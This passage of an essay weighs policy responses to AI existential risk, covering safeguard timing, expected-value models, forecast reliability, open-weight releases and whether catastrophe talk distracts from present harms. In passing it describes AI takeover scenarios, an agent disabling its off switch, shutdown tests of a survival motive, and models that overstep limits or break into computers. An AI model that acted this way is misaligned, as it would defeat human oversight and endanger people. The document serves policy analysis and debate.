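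The last row is more surprising. Waiting adds the most risk at a rate of about 10% a year, and it adds less at higher rates because the safeguard will almost certainly be late anyway. People who expect dangerous AI within a year or two still have reason to act, but they should work on measures that take months, or on delaying its arrival. At a rate of 50%, a safeguard that takes only one year has a 39% chance of being too late if work starts now and a 63% chance if it starts a year from now. Slowing development helps in the middle row too. If work starts now and a slowdown cuts the rate from 10% to 5%, the chance of being unprepared falls from 55% to 33%.

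The model leaves out the possibilities that the system might be harmless, that a safeguard might fail even if it is ready in time, and that a half-finished safeguard can be of some use. It also assumes that the chance of arrival is constant, which is unlikely. If the chance rises each year, as the trends in capability suggest, the early years are safer than the table implies and the later ones more dangerous.

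Most importantly, this calculation leaves out what people would learn by waiting. Suppose that five more years of progress taught researchers enough to build the safeguard in three years instead of eight. Waiting would then add no risk, because they would finish at the same time as if they had started now. If they learned enough to build it in five years, they would finish two years later, and at a rate of 10% the chance of being too late would be 63%, compared with 73% if they had learned nothing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum give a reason to expect some learning of this kind: researchers can study alignment better with more capable models and may get help from them.

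People can start working on the risk before they understand it well. Much of what they now know about misaligned agents comes from tests that researchers built before there was much misalignment to find. Karnofsky worries that by the time policymakers understand the risk well, it may already be too high. Someone who wants to wait should therefore be able to say what they expect to learn and why they would learn it soon enough.

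## How should a possible catastrophe be weighed against harms happening now?

Starting early on a safeguard takes money and researchers' time that could go to helping people whom AI is already harming. Economists and many philosophers would compare the two uses by expected value, multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results.

### Counting only people now alive

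About 8.2 billion people are alive today. If there is a 1% chance that AI will kill them all, the expected number of deaths is 82 million. A safety programme that cuts this risk from 1% to 0.99% therefore saves 820,000 lives in expectation, although it has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of saving everyone and will otherwise make no difference.

Suppose the same money could instead repair a faulty AI system that hospitals use to decide which patients to treat first, and that the repair would certainly save 5,000 lives. Expected value favours the safety programme by a factor of 164. But if the risk of extinction is one in a million, the same proportional cut saves only 82 lives, and the money should go to the hospitals. The two are equal when

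risk × 0.01 × 8.2 billion = 5,000,

which gives a risk of about 0.006%, or one in 16,000.

The case for the safety programme doesn't depend on assumptions about future generations. But whether it ranks above the hospitals depends on the probability of a catastrophe and the programme's effect on it, and nobody can measure either well. If the programme removed only a hundred-thousandth of a 1% risk, it would save 820 lives, and the hospitals would rank first again.

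### Jones's model

During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. The Stanford economist Charles Jones uses this as a benchmark in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), since many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade. He counts both misuse and loss of control as part of the risk from AI.

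American government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual American GDP per person (about $85,000). It can be worth more than a year's income because someone who dies at 40 would lose perhaps 40 years of life.

In Jones's model, a typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing the risk. The danger comes once, after ten years, and if humanity survives it, life goes on. The risk that remains after spending x is

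risk(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of it that money could ever remove, and α is how quickly money removes that share. The person should keep spending until another dollar would do as much good as consumption as it would by reducing the risk.

Jones sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Each of the other rows below changes one assumption.

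| Assumption | Best budget, share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% |

The budget first rises and then falls as spending becomes more effective. If spending achieves little, people are better off consuming the money, and if it achieves a great deal, they don't need to spend as much.

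Jones also gives a rough rule for when to spend nothing at all, which is when

ξ × T × W < 1.

Here ξ is the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would remove, T is the number of years until the danger, and W is the value of the lives that the removable risk puts at stake, measured in years of GDP. He values the rest of an average American's life, as of when the danger comes, at about 120 years of income. A 1% risk to that life is worth 1.2 years, and half of the risk is removable, so W is 0.6. At the baseline, ξ × T × W = 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, and the best budget is about a sixth of GDP. Nobody has data on whether ξ is 50%, as the baseline assumes, or 10%, which would lower the product to 0.6 and the best budget to zero.

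To allow for this, Jones ran ten million simulations with inputs drawn at random from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When he raised the maximum initial risk from 2% to 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These ranges are guesses as well. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million will find few runs that reflect their view, because Jones treats every value between 0% and 2% as equally likely.

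With the other inputs at their baseline, optimal spending under Jones's rule is zero if the initial risk is below about a third of a percent. The superforecasters gave a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI by the end of the century, which implies roughly 0.05% a decade. Optimal spending is therefore zero on their figure, but it is large on Hubinger's figure of over 10%. A few cheap projects might still be well worth funding at a low risk, because the model treats all safety work as one technology and some projects are surely much better than average. Jones told Gilson (2026), in an interview for Stanford's business school, that he couldn't name the exact amount to spend.

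The model also compares safety spending with ordinary consumption, so it doesn't imply that the money should come from hospitals or the fight against fraud. In principle, a country could pay for all three by consuming less.

### Adding people who don't exist yet

Jones gives no weight to future generations in his baseline. If he counts a future population as large as the present one and values each newborn's life at twice an average adult's remaining life, the budget rises from 15.8% of GDP to 29.5%. Average spending in the simulations more than doubles, to 18.4%, and the share of runs with no spending falls from 33% to 15%.

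Bostrom counted many more people in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports at least a billion people at a time, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point would then be worth a hundred million lives. The cut in the hospital example is the same size when the risk is one in a million, so the safety programme that saved 82 lives there would save a hundred million here. If we count this way, the hospitals hardly ever save more lives than the safety programme.

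Thorstad argues in *Mistakes in the Moral Mathematics of Existential Risk* that such sums are inflated, partly because they ignore the other dangers that humanity would still face. Suppose that the risk of extinction is the same in every century, at r. Humanity can then expect to last about 1/r centuries, and cutting this century's risk by a hundredth of itself gains

(r ÷ 100) × (1 ÷ r) = 1/100 of a century,

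or one year. The gain is the same whether r is 1% or 10%, because a higher risk makes the cut larger but the expected future shorter. One more year for 8.2 billion people is equivalent to about 100 million lifetimes. On Bostrom's numbers, the same cut to a 1% risk would be worth a trillion. Thorstad also points out that the population may turn out much smaller than the Earth could support.

Defenders of the larger totals reply that the present may be an unusually dangerous period. If the risk fell to 0.01% in every later century, humanity could expect to last 10,000 centuries, and cutting this century's 1% risk would be worth a hundred years instead of one. They often hope that a well-aligned superintelligence would reduce the risk this much. Thorstad doubts that anyone has given good reasons to expect such a large, lasting fall, and without one the astronomical totals are much less convincing.

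His objections hardly affect the figure of 820,000, which counts only people now alive. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, would also rather leave the distant future out of government policy. They say the argument from future generations goes too far, because it implies that humanity should reduce existential risk even if people living today must make extreme sacrifices, and a democratic government can't act on that. In their view, standard cost-benefit analysis already shows that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

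### Can anyone justify the probability?

All of these calculations need a probability, and Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that nobody has one that a government should use. A forecaster could justify a number by counting similar past events, as car insurers do, but nothing similar to extinction by AI has ever happened. A forecaster could also justify a number with a good theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of a catastrophic asteroid impact because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. Nobody has a comparable theory of technological progress and government, so forecasters of AI extinction have to rely on their own judgement.

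These judgements vary widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which forecasters spent months trying to persuade one another, but hardly anyone changed their mind. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures that were practically zero.

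A wide range of risk estimates matters only if it includes the point where the decision would change. In the hospital example that point is 0.006%, so an expert who puts the risk at 0.25% and one who puts it at 12% would both choose the safety programme. In Jones's model, however, their estimates would lead to very different budgets. Narayanan and Kapoor would say that even this range shouldn't guide the decision, because the real risk could lie far outside it.

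They don't think track records can show whom to trust either. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1%. With a standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the other is better. It takes so many because rare events make up a small part of the total score. We could learn much faster by looking only at rare events. If someone gave a 1% chance to each of 500 unrelated events and none of them happened, we would have good reason to think the estimates were too high, because the probability of that would be under 1% if they were right. The more serious problem is that a talent for predicting rare bankruptcies or floods may be useless for predicting extinction.

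Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are also too high. People often go into AI research because they believe the technology can change the world. Guessing high is also safer for forecasters, because some scoring rules set no limit on the penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor's best argument is about legitimacy, and it would hold even if the estimates were right. A government that restricts what people may do owes them an explanation they could reasonably accept, and a forecaster's opinion isn't one. In 2026 they republished their essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, with a new introduction that calls current estimates no more rigorous than those of 2024. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute on its panel of AI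 experts.

### Pascal's wager

The 17th-century mathematician Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God however unlikely it is that God exists, because hell would be infinitely bad. In their Noema essay, Richards and colleagues compare this with the case for making extinction by AI a global priority. In both arguments, any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite loss, gives an infinite expected loss, which outweighs every ordinary danger. Richards and colleagues say that someone who really accepted Pascal's wager would become a monk, and that someone who accepted the AI version might want to bomb data centres. They think most AI researchers probably don't accept it, since most want neither bombing nor controls like those on nuclear weapons research.

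This is a good objection to sums like Bostrom's, whose total is finite but so large that even a one-in-a-million risk outweighs almost anything else. It doesn't work well against the calculation for people now alive, where a low enough risk means the money should go to the hospitals, or against Jones's model, in which the best amount to spend is sometimes nothing.

Pascal's critics also pointed out that a different god might punish people for believing in the wrong one. Similarly, a measure meant to prevent extinction from AI could make it more likely. Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions on AI development could have this effect. If a restriction has a one-in-a-billion chance of saving everyone and a similar chance of dooming everyone, the size of the stakes gives no reason to adopt it.

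### Is extinction the right outcome to measure?

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal, who have spent much of their careers arguing against apocalyptic claims in environmentalism, are also sceptical of attempts to estimate the probability of doom. They think the debate has focused on far-fetched routes to extinction and neglected more plausible catastrophes. They say the RAND study set aside extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads to kill everyone, although such a war could kill hundreds of millions or even billions of people. They also find it odd that RAND could imagine an AI secretly taking over enough industry to heat the planet, but not enough to build more warheads.

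Forecasters cited by The Irish Times gave a 0.38% chance of extinction and a 2.1% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity. Extinction then accounts for about 31 million expected deaths. Catastrophes short of extinction have a probability of roughly 1.7%, so they account for more expected deaths only if they would kill over 22% of people on average. Even someone who cares only about people now alive therefore can't dismiss extinction just because a lesser catastrophe is more likely. Someone who also counts future generations will usually put extinction first, since humanity might recover from the loss of a billion people.

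### Does refusing to estimate avoid the problem?

A government that gives the money to the hospitals acts as if the risk were below one in 16,000, or as if the safety programme wouldn't work, even if it refuses to estimate the risk. Someone who commented on the 2024 essay argued that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to see how Narayanan and Kapoor can be confident that restrictions on AI are unnecessary and would probably increase the risk. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* also rejects the idea that governments can label some risks "speculative" and then give them low priority.

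People who avoid numbers also tend to fall back on intuition, which has known faults. James Hammitt, director of the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, told Broad and Metz (*AI could possibly end humanity but how are humans supposed to process*) that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. For instance, they worry more about flying than driving, although driving is more dangerous. This tendency might lead people to exaggerate the danger from AI, which is new, and to put up with fraud and biased decisions once they are used to them.

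Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that a government may refuse to act on a probability estimate because it can't explain the estimate to its citizens, even if it doesn't believe the risk is low. That position is reasonable, but it doesn't protect anyone if the risk turns out to be high. Still, the fact that every choice implies a range of probabilities doesn't make anyone's estimate more accurate.

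People can sometimes set priorities without estimating probabilities. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni told Broad and Metz that he would worry about a virus that escapes from a laboratory and kills millions rather than an AI that does the same, and called the choice "no contest". A government could similarly ask whether the risk is above or below one in 16,000, which is easier than deciding between 1% and 3%. It would still need some idea of how well the programme would work. According to another comment on the 2024 essay, AI has no clear baseline of "no safety work" to measure from, because companies try to make their products controllable anyway.

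### Precaution

The precautionary principle allows action without an estimate of how likely the harm is. In the 1992 Rio Declaration, governments agreed that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Under the same principle, governments could prepare for an AI catastrophe without proof that an agent could cause one. But judging whether a measure is cost-effective requires some of the estimates that the principle was supposed to avoid.

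Under a stricter version, people should choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Stopping AI altogether could also have terrible outcomes, although this rule appears to favour it. In an earlier paper, Jones considered AI that would raise economic growth to 10% a year but might kill everyone. He found that people should accept fairly large risks to get it if it also reduced mortality. A halt might therefore lead to the deaths of many people whom better medicine would have saved. And if restrictions made extinction more likely, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, the worst outcome would be extinction with or without a halt.

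Asking which outcomes people could undo is more useful. People could lift a pause in AI development after a year but could not reverse an extinction, which is a good reason for moderate caution. However, a year's pause would also cause irreversible harm if a patient died waiting for a new drug that it delayed.

### Measures that help on both counts

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that make sense across a wide range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. Their longer essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), treats AI as a technology that can transform society, like electricity or the internet, and not as a new species. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, describes their policy as building resilience instead of taking drastic measures. Its author thinks they underestimate how urgent alignment is and considers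 biosecurity the most concrete catastrophic risk.

Protection against engineered viruses happens to be a good example of what Narayanan and Kapoor want. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

Hazard is the chance of the dangerous event, exposure is what the event could destroy, and vulnerability is how much of that it would destroy. If AI helped someone design a deadly virus, the direct hazard would be the virus, and public health measures would reduce the damage whether or not AI helped design it.

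Say that a new virus would kill 10 million people, that there is a 5% chance of somebody releasing one in the next decade, and that better disease surveillance and faster vaccine production would save a fifth of the victims. If there is also an additional chance h that an AI beyond human control releases one, then

expected lives saved = (0.05 + h) × 10 million × 0.2 = 100,000 + 2 million × h.

If h is 1%, the programme saves 120,000 lives in expectation, and if h is one in a million, it saves 100,002. People who disagree about h by a factor of 10,000 can therefore agree to within a fifth on how much the programme is worth, so they don't have to settle their disagreement before funding it.

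Benthall suggests that without AI, people might invent the same virus somewhat later. But if that means thirty years later, AI would have deprived them of thirty years to develop vaccines. Richards and colleagues give another example of a measure that most people could support, which is keeping autonomous AI out of the nuclear chain of command. A crude, faulty system could start a war just as a superintelligence could.

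Measures like these are easy to agree on because they would be worthwhile even if the disputed part of the risk were not real, but for the same reason they may do little about that part. Vaccines, for example, would not stop an agent from disabling its off switch. If a government funded only measures that everybody supports, alignment research might get very little money.

### Who bears the harm?

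Expected value also doesn't account for who gets hurt. Suppose the faulty hospital system mostly harms poor patients, and we count each of their lives twice to make up for other disadvantages. Saving 5,000 of them then counts as much as saving 10,000 other people, and the safety programme becomes the better choice at a probability of about one in 8,000 instead of one in 16,000. That change is small compared with the disagreement about the probability itself.

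Some philosophers would compare individuals' claims instead of adding them up. If the risk is 1%, the safety programme lowers each person's chance of dying by one in 10,000, while each of the 5,000 patients will certainly die without the repair. On this view, the patients have a much stronger claim. But a government that always followed this rule could never protect a whole population from a small risk while it could still save someone from certain death, and few people would accept that.

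Fairness can also be a reason to prevent a catastrophe. Véliz told The Irish Times that the people who bear most of the risk from AI don't make the decisions, and compared those who do to the bankers in the 2008 financial crisis. She thinks some technology executives may overestimate how much their fortunes and bunkers protect them. Nobody asked the world's population whether it accepts a small chance of death so that a few companies can build more capable models. Someone who rejects every estimate of that chance can still object to the companies deciding for everyone else.

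### When the two aims conflict

In an open release, a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download and run it. If the model later turns out to be dangerous, the company can't recall the copies or shut them down. Users can also train away the model's safeguards. Limits on open releases therefore make sense to someone worried about losing control of AI.

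But as Richards and colleagues point out, such limits could make AI systems less transparent and help a few companies become monopolies. Outsiders have more difficulty checking a model for bias if they cannot inspect it. Narayanan and Kapoor add that the burden would be uneven, since people and companies who benefit from open models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. Safety research could also suffer, as some experiments on emergent misalignment used openly available models such as Qwen.

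Imagine that a ban on open releases would do as much harm as 10,000 deaths and would cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth of itself. The ban is worth having if

risk × 0.001 × 8.2 billion > 10,000,

which means a risk above about 0.12%. The median superforecaster in the 2022 tournament should then support the ban, and so should the median AI expert, while someone who thinks the risk is 0.01% should oppose it. There is no way round the disputed probability here, as there was with the virus. A compromise, such as restricting only the most capable models, would reduce the harm, but someone would still have to decide how capable is too capable.

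A government could decide by asking who should bear the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who want to restrict freedom, while a precautionary approach would place it on the company that wants to release something it can't take back. Both positions are defensible, and the choice between them is political as much as scientific.

### Can present harms add up to a catastrophe?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) argues that present harms and a future catastrophe may be connected, rather than separate problems that compete for money. She uses "decisive risk" for the familiar scenario in which an uncontrollable superintelligence openly takes over. In her alternative, "accumulative risk", AI gradually weakens economic and political institutions and creates serious vulnerabilities, making society less resilient until some event causes a collapse from which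 it can't recover.

Suppose a healthy society has a 0.1% chance each year of a shock large enough to destroy it, such as a war, a financial crash or an attack on its infrastructure. Its chance of being destroyed within 50 years is about 5%. If years of fraud, disinformation and insecure software weaken the society enough that smaller shocks would destroy it too, and the yearly chance rises to 1%, the 50-year chance rises to about 39%. This could happen even if each harm had only a small effect and no machine had goals of its own.

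Work against present harms would then also reduce existential risk. Kasirzadeh thinks this can reconcile views that seem incompatible, since it gives people who worry about extinction and people who worry about fraud and disinformation a reason to care about each other's concerns.

Some of those who warn about losing control also describe a gradual process. In the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), David Krueger, who runs the non-profit Evitable, says that people hand over more power to AI as it automates more of the economy. A bank might let an AI approve loans, or an army might let one choose targets, to keep up with competitors. Each decision may look sensible on its own, but together they leave people with less and less control.

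The accumulative view still requires estimates. Nobody can measure how much a year of disinformation weakens a society, and the jump from 0.1% to 1% in the example is no better supported than a forecaster's guess about superintelligence. Societies can also adapt to gradual harms, as they did with spam and computer viruses, and then the damage doesn't accumulate. Decisive risk may still need separate work, because even a country with strong institutions could lose control of a very capable agent.

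It would also change which present harms come first. A hiring program that rejects qualified applicants seriously harms them. But a weakness in the software that runs a country's power grid matters more for accumulative risk, even if it has not yet harmed anyone.

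## Does worry about losing control crowd out worry about present harms?

Kasirzadeh hopes that people who worry about extinction and people who worry about fraud will take up each other's concerns. Many critics instead expect one concern to crowd out the other. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a 2023 editorial in the journal Nature that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a committee of the House of Lords, the upper house of the British parliament, thought that fears for human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, although it did not rule out a catastrophe.

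People who call the debate a distraction may mean different things. They may mean that reading about rogue machines might make people worry less about biased hiring software, that a foundation might move a grant from people who study such software to alignment researchers, or that a parliament might spend its time on a law about superintelligence and never address fraud. Evidence about one of these claims doesn't settle the others, because a foundation can change its grants while the public's worries stay the same.

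### The distraction argument

Swoboda and colleagues collected versions of the argument from the press, from Thorstad's blog and from critics such as the AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who sees talk of existential threats as a diversion by people who are heavily invested in AI companies. In their reconstruction, the first premise is that discussion of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype about AI increases, and so does investment in it.
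- Technology executives dominate public discussion of AI policy while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
- Political leaders concentrate their legislative proposals on future AI.

The second premise is that if discussion of existential risk has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI does today. For each effect, Swoboda and colleagues ask whether it exists, whether the discussion causes it, and whether it would draw anyone's attention away from present harms.

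Funding for generative AI, which produces text and images, grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion. But Swoboda and colleagues know of no evidence that talk of extinction caused the increase. They think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT's success led to both the investment and the worry. More investment could also pay for work on present harms.

Executives are prominent in the debate too, but Swoboda and colleagues attribute this to the power and money executives already had. Academics, politicians and philanthropists signed the Statement on AI Risk alongside them. The researchers add that industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down their risks. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because an AI company that says its product may soon outwit everyone is also advertising the product's power to investors, whereas a cigarette company that admits cigarettes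 kill loses customers.

Swoboda and colleagues find little evidence for the third effect. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, chief executive Sundar Pichai called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline, so the company was worried about a present harm. The same year, whistleblowers complained to the US financial regulator that OpenAI's contracts prevented staff from reporting safety risks. Swoboda and colleagues infer that OpenAI was trying to restrict discussion of all harms rather than using extinction as a distraction. But a company could do both. Its executives could talk freely about a distant catastrophe, which nobody can sue them over yet, while it silences staff about particular failures.

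The second premise depends on attention being limited, so that more of it for one problem means less for another. Swoboda and colleagues cite data from 2023 suggesting that interest in AI ethics, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew as talk of extinction increased. But they accept that there are some trade-offs. Someone worried about bias might want developers to spend their time cleaning training data, which someone worried about a takeover might consider useless.

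They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported. That seems fair given the evidence they had, but much of it consists of single examples, and a lack of evidence for distraction is not strong evidence that it doesn't happen. Critics who ask about motives could also point out that one of the authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause.

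### An experiment with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) directly tested whether talk of extinction makes ordinary people worry less about present harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced each sample for ideology and gender, and nobody took part twice.

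One group read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic risk, each with a short opening text. A second group read five about immediate harms, a third read five about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had adapted the headlines and texts from real news items, using the style of the New York Times throughout so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

Participants then judged several possible outcomes. Depending on the experiment, they rated whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely it was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. If stories about catastrophe distract people from immediate harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the control group does. The table shows the differences that Hoes and Gilardi found.

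| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Effect of catastrophe headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | 0.67 |

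The p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines have no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the 69 effects existed, about three of the tests would give p-values below the usual threshold of 0.05.

Only one row suggests distraction. In May, people who had read about catastrophe expected immediate harms to have less impact, but the result just missed the significance threshold after adjustment. The effect did not recur in June, when the margin of error, calculated from the unadjusted p-value, ran from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The experiments therefore make a large distraction effect on this rating unlikely, but they don't exclude a small one.

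Headlines about catastrophe did lead people to rate AI as more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on the five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. So participants were paying attention, and their greater worry about catastrophe did not reduce their worry about present harms.

But the participants read five headlines once and answered straight away, while critics have in mind years of news coverage. A newspaper also has limited space, so stories about extinction can take the place of stories about biased software. The experiment didn't capture this, because it compared people who read headlines with people who read nothing. Comparing the group that read about catastrophe with the group that read about immediate harms would come closer to doing so.

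Rating scales also let people give both dangers an eight out of ten without choosing between them. They would have to choose if researchers asked them to divide an imaginary $100 between work on extinction and work on fraud. Hoes and Gilardi asked some participants to rank outcomes and to support a petition for responsible AI development, but their short article relies on the ratings to test for distraction.

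The 2026 review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* concludes that the experiments weigh against a simple version of the argument that worry about losing control distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulatory attention. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can make its documented social and environmental harms less visible.

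### Did the money and the laws move?

We can't tell from the share or amount of funding for present harms whether worry about existential risk has diverted money from them, because that depends on what the funder would have spent otherwise. Suppose a foundation spent $10 million on AI in 2022, all of it on present harms, and in 2026 spends $30 million, with $12 million going to present harms and $18 million to alignment. A critic could point out that the share for present harms fell from 100% to 40%, and a defender could point out that the amount rose by $2 million. But if the foundation would have spent $15 million on present harms had it never heard of existential risk, the worry diverted $3 million from that work, even though funding for it grew.

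Continued funding for AI ethics organisations therefore shows only that funders didn't abandon this work. A better test would be to compare funders who took up existential risk after 2022 with similar funders who did not. If grants for present harms grew equally fast in both groups, it would look unlikely that existential risk had diverted money from present harms. Researchers could make the same comparison for people's time, which is harder to expand than money. A university can't quickly train twice as many specialists, so a new alignment institute might recruit people who would otherwise have studied bias.

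Swoboda and colleagues point out that California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills in 2024 against deepfakes and other fake content but vetoed one about catastrophic risks from the largest AI models. He worried that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies and thought it overlooked risks from smaller, specialised models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, disinformation, fraud and job losses. The British government, by contrast, concentrated on existential risk at its 2023 AI Safety Summit, which Swoboda and colleagues compare to a climate summit that puts global warming ahead of air pollution.

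*Big bang, low bar* notes that discussion of existential risk had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before that summit. In these examples, though, the subject featured more in speeches and meetings than in legislation.

There are also few examples. A proper test would require counting how many bills addressed each kind of risk in many countries over several years, how many passed, and how much time legislators spent on them. It would also require some idea of how legislators would otherwise have spent that time, since a parliament that drops a bill on superintelligence might turn to farm subsidies rather than present AI harms.

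Events in the United States since then don't fit the distraction argument very well. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and Trump rejected the idea, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Trump's limits on state regulation can weaken protection against present harms, but they are hard to blame on worry about extinction when he opposes a slowdown.

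Thorstad makes a different claim, that politicians use existential risk to draw attention away from their failure to deal with current problems. September's voluntary accord might be an example, since it gave leaders something to announce without requiring anything of anyone. To show that it distracted from present harms, one would have to find a measure against fraud or bias that the government would otherwise have taken.

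### Do companies warn of catastrophe for their own gain?

Some critics think AI companies talk about catastrophe because it is good for business. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity company SentinelOne who sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, calls doomsday arguments "sci-fi" in CityNews' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios* (2026). He says they tempt AI companies because they help to "recruit certain types of folks". The Nature editorial argued that talk of doomsday attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. Thorstad thinks companies use such talk to appear concerned about safety, which reduces the pressure on them to deal with the harm they already cause.

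A large company could also gain from a rule that hurts its rivals more. If a law required every developer to spend $20 million a year on safety tests, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion, but more than the entire revenue of a start-up that takes in $15 million. The large company might therefore welcome the law, although it seems to be a burden. The bill Newsom vetoed would not have worked this way, because it focused on the largest models.

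Some of these accusations conflict. If warnings of catastrophe weaken calls for regulation, they are a poor way to obtain rules that keep out competitors. Swoboda and colleagues think companies would take a risk by using such warnings as a distraction, because a frightened public would probably demand more regulation.

The charge would be more convincing if internal messages showed executives laughing at dangers they describe in public, or if companies warned the public shortly before raising money and went quiet when a strict law was close to passing. The strongest evidence against it would come from people who issue warnings even though they lose something by doing so, and from companies that give up profits.

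In a resignation post that appears in Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026), Coxon wrote that "this is not a marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers often choose careful words for the press to sound sensible, but express fear in private. If he is right, they understate their fear in public, which is the opposite of what the marketing charge predicts. However, this is only one person's account of private conversations. Hubinger's admission that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence is also hard to explain as advertising.

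Palisade Research has since published interviews with 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which the Czech technology site Smartmania summarises in *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, puts the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda, the Google DeepMind researcher whose shutdown tests gave evidence against a survival motive, puts it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high. He says he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also at Google DeepMind, tells viewers to be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her.

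The interviews are good evidence that some insiders are sincere, but not of how common their views are. Palisade found people through its own contacts, and people with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview. Palisade acknowledges that members of safety teams are over-represented, and it has released only 12 of its 22 recordings.

The companies' pauses in 2026 cost them money, so they are better evidence than words that the companies' warnings are sincere. Suppose someone initially thinks a company is equally likely to be sincere or to be warning only for publicity. If a sincere company would be three times as likely as an insincere one to shelve a major model that oversteps its limits, a shelved release raises the probability of sincerity from 50% to 75%. But even a company that doesn't care about extinction has good reason to hold back a model that might break into other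 people's computers, since releasing it would anger customers and create legal trouble. If sincerity makes the decision only one and a half times as likely, the probability rises only to 60%. The evidence would be stronger if a company held back a profitable model that had caused no trouble yet, solely because of what its successors might do.

According to Smartmania, Irving told Reuters that companies exaggerate how far the problem is purely one of coordination, and that they could stop on their own. A critic could take their failure to stop as a sign that they don't believe their own warnings. They might equally believe the warnings but expect less careful rivals to carry on without them.

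People can also have mixed motives. An executive may fear a catastrophe and also notice that saying so attracts talented staff. Whether a warning is sincere or cynical, it could draw attention away from present harms or fail to, so we can't infer its effect from a company's motives.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In October 2025, YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) reports that 53% thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity, and 63% thought it was somewhat or very likely to become too advanced for humans to control.

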